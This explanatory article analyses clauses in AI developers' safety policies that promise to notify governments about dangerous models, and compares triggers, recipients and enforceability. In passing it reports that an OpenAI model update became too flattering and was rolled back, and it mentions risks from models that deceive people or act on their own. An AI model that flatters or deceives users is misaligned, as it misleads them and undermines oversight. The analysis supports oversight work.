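# Government Notification Clauses in Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

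## What a government notification clause is and where it came from

A government notification clause is a sentence in an AI developer's published safety policy in which the developer promises to inform a government under stated conditions, typically when tests show that a model has acquired a dangerous ability or needs stronger protection. The companies that write these clauses build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. They began publishing these policies in 2023, when no law required them to. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act have since made some reports to government compulsory, so a developer may now have to give two notices about the same model, one under its own policy and one under a statute.

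### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A government notification clause is part of a safety framework, the policy in which a developer explains how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when it finds one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Their names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most follow much the same sequence of steps.

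A developer starts from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each route, the developer defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it will strengthen its safeguards. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. It reaches the higher Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole process of making one through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

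Developers then test the model, generally before release, and many also test during training and after release. They try to elicit everything the model can do so that they do not underestimate it. If the results reach a threshold, developers apply security measures and deployment safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can remove most other safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get the model to do. According to *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind then writes a "safety case", an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which a corporate governance body must approve before general release. For cases where protections fall short, nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include conditions for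 halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

METR's list of nine common elements of safety frameworks does not include notifying a government. The nearest element is "accountability", which covers all kinds of internal and external oversight. The drafter of a notification clause has to choose when the developer must notify the government. Notice sent as soon as tests show that a model has reached a threshold gives officials the most time, but the finding may still be provisional. If the developer waits until it has built the safeguards, it can send a fuller account, but less time is left before release. If the clause applies only when safeguards fail, the government won't be told about any dangerous model whose safeguards the developer believes are working.

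The threshold can affect the choice of what triggers a notice. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A notice tied to the release date would therefore arrive after a period that OpenAI itself treats as dangerous. By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks, Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, have no capability thresholds, so a clause that depends on crossing one would never be triggered under them.

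### Advance warnings and incident reports

Two sorts of notice go to governments, and they differ in whether anything has gone wrong yet.

An advance warning reports a dangerous capability before any harm occurs. For example, a developer might find in testing that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and tell a government office while the model is still in-house. In its February 2025 post, Google DeepMind cautiously promised this type of warning, saying it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" about a model that had reached one of the company's thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

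An incident report comes after the event. An intruder copies the weights of that same model, say, and the developer reports the theft.

An incident is usually easier to pin down than a capability finding. A theft is a definite event that someone discovers on a particular day, whereas a capability finding emerges from weeks of testing and ends in a judgement that specialists can dispute. This makes it easier for lawmakers to set a deadline for reporting an incident. In practice, though, the two notices depend on each other. An official who reads that someone has stolen a model's weights needs to know what the model can do, and without an earlier warning the developer has to explain that in the incident report too, during an emergency.

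### The five questions a clause must answer

Anyone drafting a clause, or judging whether a company has kept one, needs answers to the same five questions.

1. What triggers the notice? It could be a test result, a decision to strengthen safeguards, an incident, or a plain fact such as the amount of computing that went into training. Where the trigger is the developer's own judgement, an outsider who sees no notice cannot tell whether the developer broke its promise or had nothing to report.

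2. Who is told? "The government" might mean a testing institute, an intelligence agency, a state emergency office or the White House. These bodies differ a good deal in what they can understand and in what they have the power to do.

3. By when? A deadline needs a starting event as well as a length. Seventy-two hours from the first worrying test result and seventy-two hours from a committee's confirmation of it can be weeks apart.

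4. What does the notice say, and under what protection? A bare statement that a model has crossed a threshold gives officials little to act on. A full account of how the model helps to build a weapon could itself help someone build one if it leaked, and it would probably contain trade secrets as well.

5. What follows? The recipient might put questions to the developer, run its own tests, warn other agencies, or file the notice and do nothing. The developer, for its part, may or may not have to wait for an answer before it releases the model.

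### History: 2023 to January 2025

Promises to share information with governments about dangerous models go back at least to July 2023, when seven AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

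The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) has eight commitments, one of them on information sharing. Under its broad heading, companies would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The text below the heading is much narrower. Companies would establish or join a forum that develops shared safety standards and "can facilitate" the exchange of information, and would engage closely with governments "as appropriate". A company could meet this commitment by joining an industry body, without reporting on a particular model. The text doesn't specify what would trigger a report, which office would receive it, or when it would be due.

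It was also not legally binding. The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the wording does not make clear whether a state or European law would count. When FedScoop asked sixteen signatories whether they planned to stick to the commitments, Inflection AI and Scale AI said they did, and Scale added that it looked forward to working with the Trump administration. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

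Compulsion came with the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require continuing reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to report:

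- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, together with whatever the company had done in response.

Until federal guidance on red-team testing existed, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

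The reporting duty depended on computing power. It applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. A company can work out whether its model exceeds such a threshold before anyone has tested it, and cannot avoid the duty by judging the model safe. But computing power measures the size of the training effort, so the threshold includes large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in 2024, and observed that the lowest computing threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

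The duty bound companies for about a year. On January 26, 2024, BIS issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to Fox News, the White House announced shortly afterwards that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The act, passed in 1950, allows the president to demand information from industry for national defence.

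Whether the Defense Production Act covered AI safety tests was disputed. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that it did not, because the statute defines "national defense" narrowly and earlier presidents had used it for tangible crises of supply and production. BIS relied on the act's explicit power to gather information for studies of the defence industrial base. It reasoned that makers of military equipment and security software were adopting AI models, so the government had to know which models were reliable and secure, and what dangerous capabilities it might have to counteract. This argument is easier to accept for questions about supply and security than for a general duty to report how much information about pathogens a commercial chatbot can provide. BIS did, however, tie even such test results to the need to prepare for adversaries armed with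 these models.

BIS proposed a permanent version of the duty in the Federal Register (2024) that September, and the proposed rule is the only text of this period that comes close to covering all five questions. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would notify BIS by email on one of four fixed dates a year. BIS would reply with questions on the same subjects as the executive order, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. The Defense Production Act would keep the answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. BIS explained why it wanted the information, but the rule would give it no power to delay a model's release, and because notifications would be quarterly, a company with an alarming test result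 would have no duty to report it immediately.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revoking order did not replace the reporting duty, but it required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 later renewed federal attention to the most advanced models, but its oversight is voluntary and does not include licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

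The safety frameworks themselves stem more from a summit in Seoul. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what the company would do on reaching them, including, in the extreme case, not developing or deploying the model at all.

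The relevant paragraph on governments calls for public transparency, except where details would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A company that withholds such details from the public "should still share" them, as appropriate, with "trusted actors", including the companies' "home governments". This is closer to a notification clause than anything in the White House commitments, because it covers confidential detail about a company's thresholds and its response to reaching them, and it identifies a recipient. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. For most of the best-known signatories, this was the US government, although the British government had helped to organise the pledge.

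The Seoul text is voluntary and sets no deadline for notifying governments. It also uses "should", which is weaker than the "will" that introduces the paragraph. Four more companies had signed by December 2025, bringing the total to twenty, while METR's comparison included twelve published frameworks. Even a company that published its framework on time did not have to include a notification clause, because it had committed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models.

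## What each developer has promised

Among seven of the largest frontier developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to be the only two that have published a promise to tell a government about a dangerous model. Anthropic's promise was firmer, but its current policy no longer contains it. Google DeepMind's is an aim with several conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists "No information found" for OpenAI, Meta and xAI in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

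### Anthropic

Anthropic makes the firmest promise, in a single sentence of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025. The company "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" once the ASL-2 Standard is no longer enough for a model. That standard, Anthropic's baseline set of safeguards, included training models to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security against most opportunistic attackers. The next level, the ASL-3 Standard, adds protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model's weights by attackers without state backing.

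Under Anthropic's policy, a model could require stronger protections before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. The company tested whether a notably more capable model was far enough below the capability thresholds. If it could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. On a plain reading, it would then also have to notify the government.

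Anthropic set two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 safeguards. A model would reach the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It would reach the second, which required only the security half of the ASL-3 Standard, if it could fully do the job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, but listed them as a capability that needed investigation and might later require stronger safeguards. A model that could automate sophisticated destructive attacks would therefore not have required a notice unless the company had first decided to raise its protections.

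The sentence doesn't identify an agency, set a deadline or describe what the notice should contain. A one-line email to a federal office, sent months after the model's release, would arguably have satisfied it.

A footnote deals with models that Anthropic does not deploy publicly. The company promised to publish summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards when it released a model. If it only continued training or made limited deployments, it wrote that it "will likely instead share evaluation details" with a relevant US government entity. The main clause already covered such models, because it depended on the protection a model needed, not on whether it was released. The footnote adds evaluation details, which would tell officials much more than a bare notice. But it is a weaker commitment than the main clause because it begins "We currently expect", which makes it a forecast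 of what the company would probably do.

Two other footnotes in version 2.2 involve governments. In one, Anthropic said it kept a confidential list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that concerned it, and planned to share the list with organisations such as AI safety institutes. In the other, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and said it would then make a case for regulation to the US government. Officials would not learn from either the list or the case for regulation that a particular Anthropic model had become dangerous.

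Version 2.2 remained in force until February 24, 2026. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, and it was still the newest in METR's *Published company policies*, an index of safety frameworks, on November 19. Its governance section contains eight measures:

- a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy;
- regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy;
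- access to unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees;
- a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy;
- a ban on agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns;
- internal reviews of how the company carries out the policy;
- a third-party review of procedure about once a year;
- a process for changing the policy and publishing the changes.

None of the eight is a notice to a government.

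Anthropic's change log does not mention the removal, although the company undertook in version 2.2 to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". In the log in version 3.4, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. The entries for the four later versions cover narrower changes, none of them about notifying governments, so the clause most probably disappeared in the February rewrite. The web page on which Anthropic (2026) tracks the policy's history does not mention the removal either. It offers marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic described its governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". Anyone who monitors such clauses therefore has to compare the full texts.

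Two passages in version 3.4 come closest to replacing the clause. The first applies to models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and "share this content with policymakers". Officials would learn about the threat, which may be more useful to them than learning about a model, but Anthropic could share this content without revealing that one of its own models had reached the threshold. The passage appears in a column that Anthropic describes as an overview of commitments from elsewhere in the policy and in associated documents. Since no other section of the policy contains it, it may come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

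Anthropic revised the threshold for sharing in May 2026. In version 3.0, it covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It now covers models that can substitute for the scarce specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing novel weapons, and the minimum scale of harm has dropped to events comparable to COVID-19. The wording about policymakers stayed the same, but it now applies to a different set of models. Because the clause depends on this threshold, its scope will change whenever Anthropic redefines the threshold.

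The second passage gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. This deadline covers risks from automated AI research and from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It does not cover biological or chemical weapons, so it would not apply to an unreleased model whose only new danger was its knowledge of pathogens. Officials would also receive the analysis at the same time as everyone else. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic reserves the right to redact anything that others could exploit to cause harm, which is the detail a security agency would most want to see.

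A replacement could also appear outside the policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of California's SB 53, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers how it evaluates models, reduces risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) also highlights incident response. Neither account mentions an advance warning to the US government, but both are summaries, so the framework may still include one.

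The legal force of a notification promise depends on which document contains it. The extract from SB 53 in METR's comparison requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Anthropic has designated its compliance framework for that purpose, so it would have a statutory duty to comply with a notification clause there. The same clause in its voluntary policy would not obviously create that duty. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 ensures that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The practices it was referring to included publishing safety frameworks and evaluation results, but not privately notifying the federal government. About two months later, Anthropic replaced the voluntary policy that contained its promise to do so.

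### Google DeepMind

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework still includes the company's February 2025 promise to "aim to share" information with governments, according to the Future of Life Institute. The promise applies if Google itself concludes that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company's term for a capability threshold, and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Even then, Google aims to share information only "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI".

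A model that reaches a CCL calls for a notice only if Google also concludes that its safeguards leave the risk unmitigated, that the remaining risk is material and that telling officials would help. Under Anthropic's old clause, the need for stronger safeguards was enough to trigger a notice. If both companies had found that a model could help novices build a biological weapon, and both trusted their safeguards, only Anthropic would have had to give notice.

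The process in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) suggests that these conditions might rarely be met. When Google judges whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' public models can do. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google regards the additional risk from its own release as probably low. For misuse, it requires this assessment only before external deployment, so it could keep a dangerous model in-house without the safeguards that a release would need. Officials might well consider such a model an unmitigated risk, but Google could reply that a model nobody outside the company can use poses no material risk to the public.

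Version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026, also introduces Tracked Capability Levels. These lie below the CCLs and mark significant rather than severe risks, such as those from chemical and biological weapons. A clause that mentions only CCLs would not apply to these lower levels.

Under the part of version 3.1 on assessing risks, Google "may engage relevant external actors, including governments", where appropriate, to inform its development and deployment practices. The purpose is to get advice, so a meeting at which officials commented on Google's testing methods would fit this sentence even if Google did not discuss a particular model. The sentence therefore does not replace the "aim to share" clause. Readers can check section 5.2, "Disclosures", to see whether version 3.1 keeps that clause.

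### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute checked whether each company had a framework for reporting serious incidents and a commitment to notify governments when a model crosses a red line. In November 2025, it found neither at OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no incident-reporting framework at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An entry of "No information found" is good evidence, but not proof, that a company had made no such commitment, because a search can miss a sentence deep in a long policy.

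OpenAI told the institute how it responds to incidents. It can roll back a model worldwide or restrict what the model does, and it had recently rolled back an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. It has escalation thresholds and on-call staff, and its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams work together. The part of the answer that the institute quotes does not mention telling anyone outside OpenAI about an incident.

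METR's December 2025 comparison covers the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares that document with a separate OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, and a search for a notification clause has to include both. OpenAI also announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026 and in September published a framework for disclosing misalignment, so the institute's finding does not settle what the company promises now. Misalignment concerns how a model behaves, while the High and Critical thresholds concern what it can do, so a promise to disclose misalignment would not by itself oblige OpenAI to report a well-behaved model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

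Meta has committed to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold in the company's Frontier AI Framework and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, according to the passage that METR quotes. Google DeepMind would aim to inform a government in roughly the same situation. The institute found no similar promise from Meta, so the company could halt a project because of a catastrophic risk without disclosing the finding.

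xAI uses looser language throughout. Its Risk Management Framework outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute noted that xAI aims for public transparency about its risk management policies, but publishing a policy does not tell a government what the company has found in a particular model.

OpenAI and Meta have, however, agreed to tell their competitors about dangerous capabilities, under an information-sharing agreement they signed with Anthropic and Google. The agreement is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The last category is what a government would want in an advance warning. But the agreement is between companies, and the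 Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use it in practice. The regular public reports on misuse from OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide advance warning either, because they describe what malicious users have already done.

The institute's most specific example came from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which reported in a survey that it had set up a "24-hour communication protocol" and points of contact with relevant government agencies for particular risks such as biology and cyberattacks. This is the company's own account, and "24-hour" could mean either a line that is always open or a one-day deadline. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind promised to set up such contacts.

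These findings are about a year old. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. The institute still judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

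### Microsoft and Amazon

METR quotes the core of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and uses the rating to decide on safeguards and deployment. Amazon requires the development team to apply appropriate safeguards once a model crosses a "Critical Capability Threshold". Neither passage gives a government any role. But both passages are about safeguards, and a promise to notify could appear elsewhere in the documents, so it is unconfirmed whether either framework has a notification clause.

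### The promises side by side

The table includes the passages closest to a notification clause as well as the clauses themselves.

| Developer | Version and date | Trigger | Verb | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Model "requires stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard" | "will notify" | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | Not specified |
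| Anthropic | Same version, footnote | Model stays in training or limited deployment | "will likely" share | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | "evaluation details" |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | No notification clause. Nearest passage: model reaches the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons | "will" share | "policymakers" | None | Threat pathways and policy recommendations |
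| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 2025 | Model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" | "aim to share" | "appropriate government authorities" | None | "relevant information" |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 (section on assessing risks) | "Where appropriate" | "may engage" | "external actors, including governments" | None | Not specified |
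| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | No clause found in November 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of late 2025 | No clause found in November 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of late 2025 | No clause found in November 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | Unconfirmed | – | – | – | – |
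| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | Unconfirmed | – | – | – | – |

The deadline column lists no date or number of days, so none of these passages gives an official grounds to complain that a notice is late.

### Whether anyone could show a breach

To show that a developer broke its promise, an outsider would have to establish that the trigger occurred, that the wording then required the developer to act, and that it didn't. The second point depends on the verb. "Will" obliges the developer to act. "Aim to" obliges it only to have the intention, so a company that shared nothing can claim it had meant to. "May" gives permission, so the developer can't breach it. "Will likely" is a prediction, so a developer that doesn't act has predicted wrongly but hasn't broken a promise.

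Anthropic's old clause was hard to enforce even though it said "will". An outsider could often have seen that the trigger had occurred, because the company promised to publish summaries of its safeguards reports when it released a model. Showing that no notice followed would have been harder. The "relevant" body could have been the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, an intelligence agency or several others, and Anthropic did not promise to reveal which it had chosen. An investigator would have needed a denial from every body that might count. The clause also set no deadline, so the company could have said that the notice was still coming.

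Another footnote said that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive, and would aim to clarify the point in the next update. The policy therefore allowed the chief executive to decide that a phone call to one official counted as notice to a "relevant" entity. People with inside access were better placed to find a breach. Staff could report one anonymously, and the outside firm that reviewed compliance each year could have asked to see the notice, but Anthropic had not fixed the list of commitments that the firm would check.

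Google DeepMind's clause is even harder to breach, because each of its conditions depends on the company's own view. If a leaked document showed that a model had reached a CCL and that Google had told no government, Google could reply that it considered the risk mitigated, or not material, or that the authorities it contacted informally were the "appropriate" ones, or that sharing would not have made frontier AI safer. In version 3.1, Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Only internal records showing that the company had called the risk unmitigated and material, and then made no attempt to share anything, would come close to proving a breach.

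These qualifiers give developers flexibility. A developer writing a clause in 2025 cannot know which office will have the expertise two years later, and a rigid list of contents could force it to send dangerous details to people who cannot protect them. A drafter can keep most of this flexibility and still make the promise checkable by specifying the facts an outsider would need. For example, Anthropic's sentence could have read: "Within ten days of the Responsible Scaling Officer's decision that a model requires the ASL-3 Standard, we will notify the Commerce Department in writing, and we will publish the date of the notice when we release the model." This version names the recipient, which the original left undefined, and ties the deadline to a recorded decision. The contents of the notice stay confidential, but the published date lets anyone see whether the company sent it.

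The rewritten sentence is still weak for models that a developer never releases, because the date would never become public. The developer could give the date to its outside reviewer, who would state in its published report whether the notice went out on time.

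## Choosing what should set off a notice

An earlier notice lets a government do more, but it is also more likely to be a false alarm. A developer usually learns that a model is dangerous in stages, and a clause can require notice at any of them. Frontier AI has no long public record of such notices, so a drafter has to estimate how often each trigger would cause false alarms from how it works.

### From forecast to harm

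The earliest trigger is a forecast that a model is nearing a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "early warning evaluations" with their own alert thresholds. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) goes further, calling for developers to report precursors, the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires, as soon as internal tests reveal them. It compares precursors to the locksmithing a thief has to learn before he can rob a vault.

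At this stage a government has time for slow work, such as studying whether the electricity grid can withstand more frequent cyberattacks or asking DNA synthesis companies to develop better screening of orders. Both examples come from *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a US clearing house that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond. Officials could also use developers' own accident scenarios in planning exercises, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests.

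False alarms would be most common here, because many harmless models have the early precursors too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) nevertheless recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would halt work. But that paper is about a project run by the US government, where the reports go to the project's own leaders. A false alarm causes fewer problems there than when a company writes to an outside agency.

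The next possible trigger is a test result that cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Officials can still run their own tests and ask the company to guard the model's weights more closely before the public has access. False alarms remain frequent, and their number depends on the quality of the tests. If every strong model passes a virology quiz, the quiz cannot show that any of them is safe. *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for governments to learn of dangerous models before release, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to convert into a level of risk.

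This trigger can also discourage testing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since a developer that tests less thoroughly has fewer unfavorable results to report. It suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from their reports.

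Triggering notice by a formal decision that the model has crossed the threshold should produce fewer false alarms, because someone has weighed the evidence. Officials can still take much the same actions, but have less time. The developer also controls when it makes the decision and what counts as crossing. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore gives the company a score of only 25% for outside validation of its risk models.

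A developer can decide that a model needs stronger safeguards before determining whether it has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic's old policy allowed. Some of these models will later prove harmless, so requiring a notice at this point produces more false alarms than waiting for a formal finding that the model crossed the threshold. But the notice is still accurate if it reports both the decision and the uncertainty about the model. Officials can then comment on the safeguards while engineers are building them, and can prepare other agencies for the release.

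If developers must notify the government only when they find that risk remains after safeguards, false alarms should be rare, because few companies will say this about their own product without good evidence. But by then officials are left mainly with urgent measures, such as pressing for a delay or warning the agencies most likely to be affected. Google DeepMind's clause works this way, although the company had considered an earlier trigger. According to Pistillo and Stix, its 2024 framework mentioned exploring alerts to outside bodies when a model met "evaluation thresholds". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Google's clause as a source of early warning but leaves out the condition that the risk be unmitigated.

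The last trigger is actual harm. People seldom doubt that something has happened, though they may dispute whether the model caused it. Officials can help contain the damage, investigate, and warn others who are exposed. The developer can block users, switch off features or withdraw the model, but Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, points out that few or none of these measures work once the weights are public.

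### One model under six triggers

Suppose a developer is training a model with strong biology skills. An interim check on 15 February passes an alert threshold. In the full tests on 1 March, novices plan some steps towards a known pathogen better with the model's help, but the improvement is too small to settle whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. On 15 March the developer decides, as a precaution, to apply stronger safeguards. The safeguards are ready on 10 April, the developer judges them adequate, and it releases the model on 20 April. Each clause below makes the notice due on the day its trigger occurs.

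| Trigger | Notice due | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that the threshold is near | 15 February | About nine weeks |
| Test result that cannot rule the threshold out | 1 March | 50 days |
| Formal decision that the model has crossed the threshold | Never, because the company acted only as a precaution | – |
| Decision that the model needs stronger safeguards | 15 March | 36 days |
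| Finding that risk remains after safeguards | Never, because the company judged its safeguards adequate | – |
| Actual harm | The day of the harm, if there is any | Probably none |

Two of the six clauses do not trigger a notice, even though the company followed its own policy throughout. The clause that requires a formal decision is easy to fix by extending it to a model that the company "treats as having crossed" the threshold. The notice would then be due on 15 March.

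The clause about remaining risk is harder to fix, because the company that built the safeguards also judges them. If it had found them inadequate on 10 April, officials would have had ten days. An official might argue that the risk was unmitigated from 15 March, when the company decided it needed safeguards it had not yet built, but the company could reply, as Google did, that an in-house model poses no material risk to the public. A government most needs to hear from a developer that overestimates its safeguards, but that developer would not send a notice under this clause.

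Kolt and colleagues raise another possibility, tying disclosure to a date. A clause requiring notice 30 days before release would make it due on 21 March, whatever the tests showed. This avoids arguments about thresholds, which they acknowledge may be harder to define than a date. But if the company kept the model for its own staff, the notice would never be due.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says that early notice helps only while hostile actors either do not know about the capability or cannot obtain a model that has it. The time before release matters because release can end both conditions at once if the safeguards fail. Thirty-six days would probably be enough for officials to test the safeguards and brief the health agencies, but hardly enough for DNA synthesis companies to develop new screening.

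The decision to strengthen safeguards is therefore the best trigger for a firm promise to notify. It happens on a recorded date, usually before release, and doesn't require anyone to prove what the model can do. The slower preparations need an earlier and more routine update, sent when a forecast passes an alert threshold. A company that reads ambiguous tests as reassuring will never decide to strengthen safeguards, so a drafter could also require notice when ambiguous results are still unresolved after a fixed number of days.

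### Advance warning or incident reports

Every trigger except actual harm can produce an advance warning, and the main argument for advance warning is that it gives a government time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* illustrates this with an invented case. A company finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and reports it. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms the result, and officials work with the company to find and patch weak points using the model. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have minimal effect.

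The story assumes the test was right and an agency was ready to act. The same proposal, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, gives reasons to doubt both. Many of the experts said current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. As a result, worried companies could report so much that they overwhelm the recipients, or report too little for fear that legal protections wouldn't cover them. According to the proposal, there was also no federal agency clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own.

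Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a similar objection to safety frameworks in general. Repeated false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha wants developers and governments to file in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, so that each knows how the others would respond. These are good reasons to plan the response along with the trigger, but not to wait for harm before giving notice. An agency with no plan would also struggle with an incident report, and would have less time to improvise.

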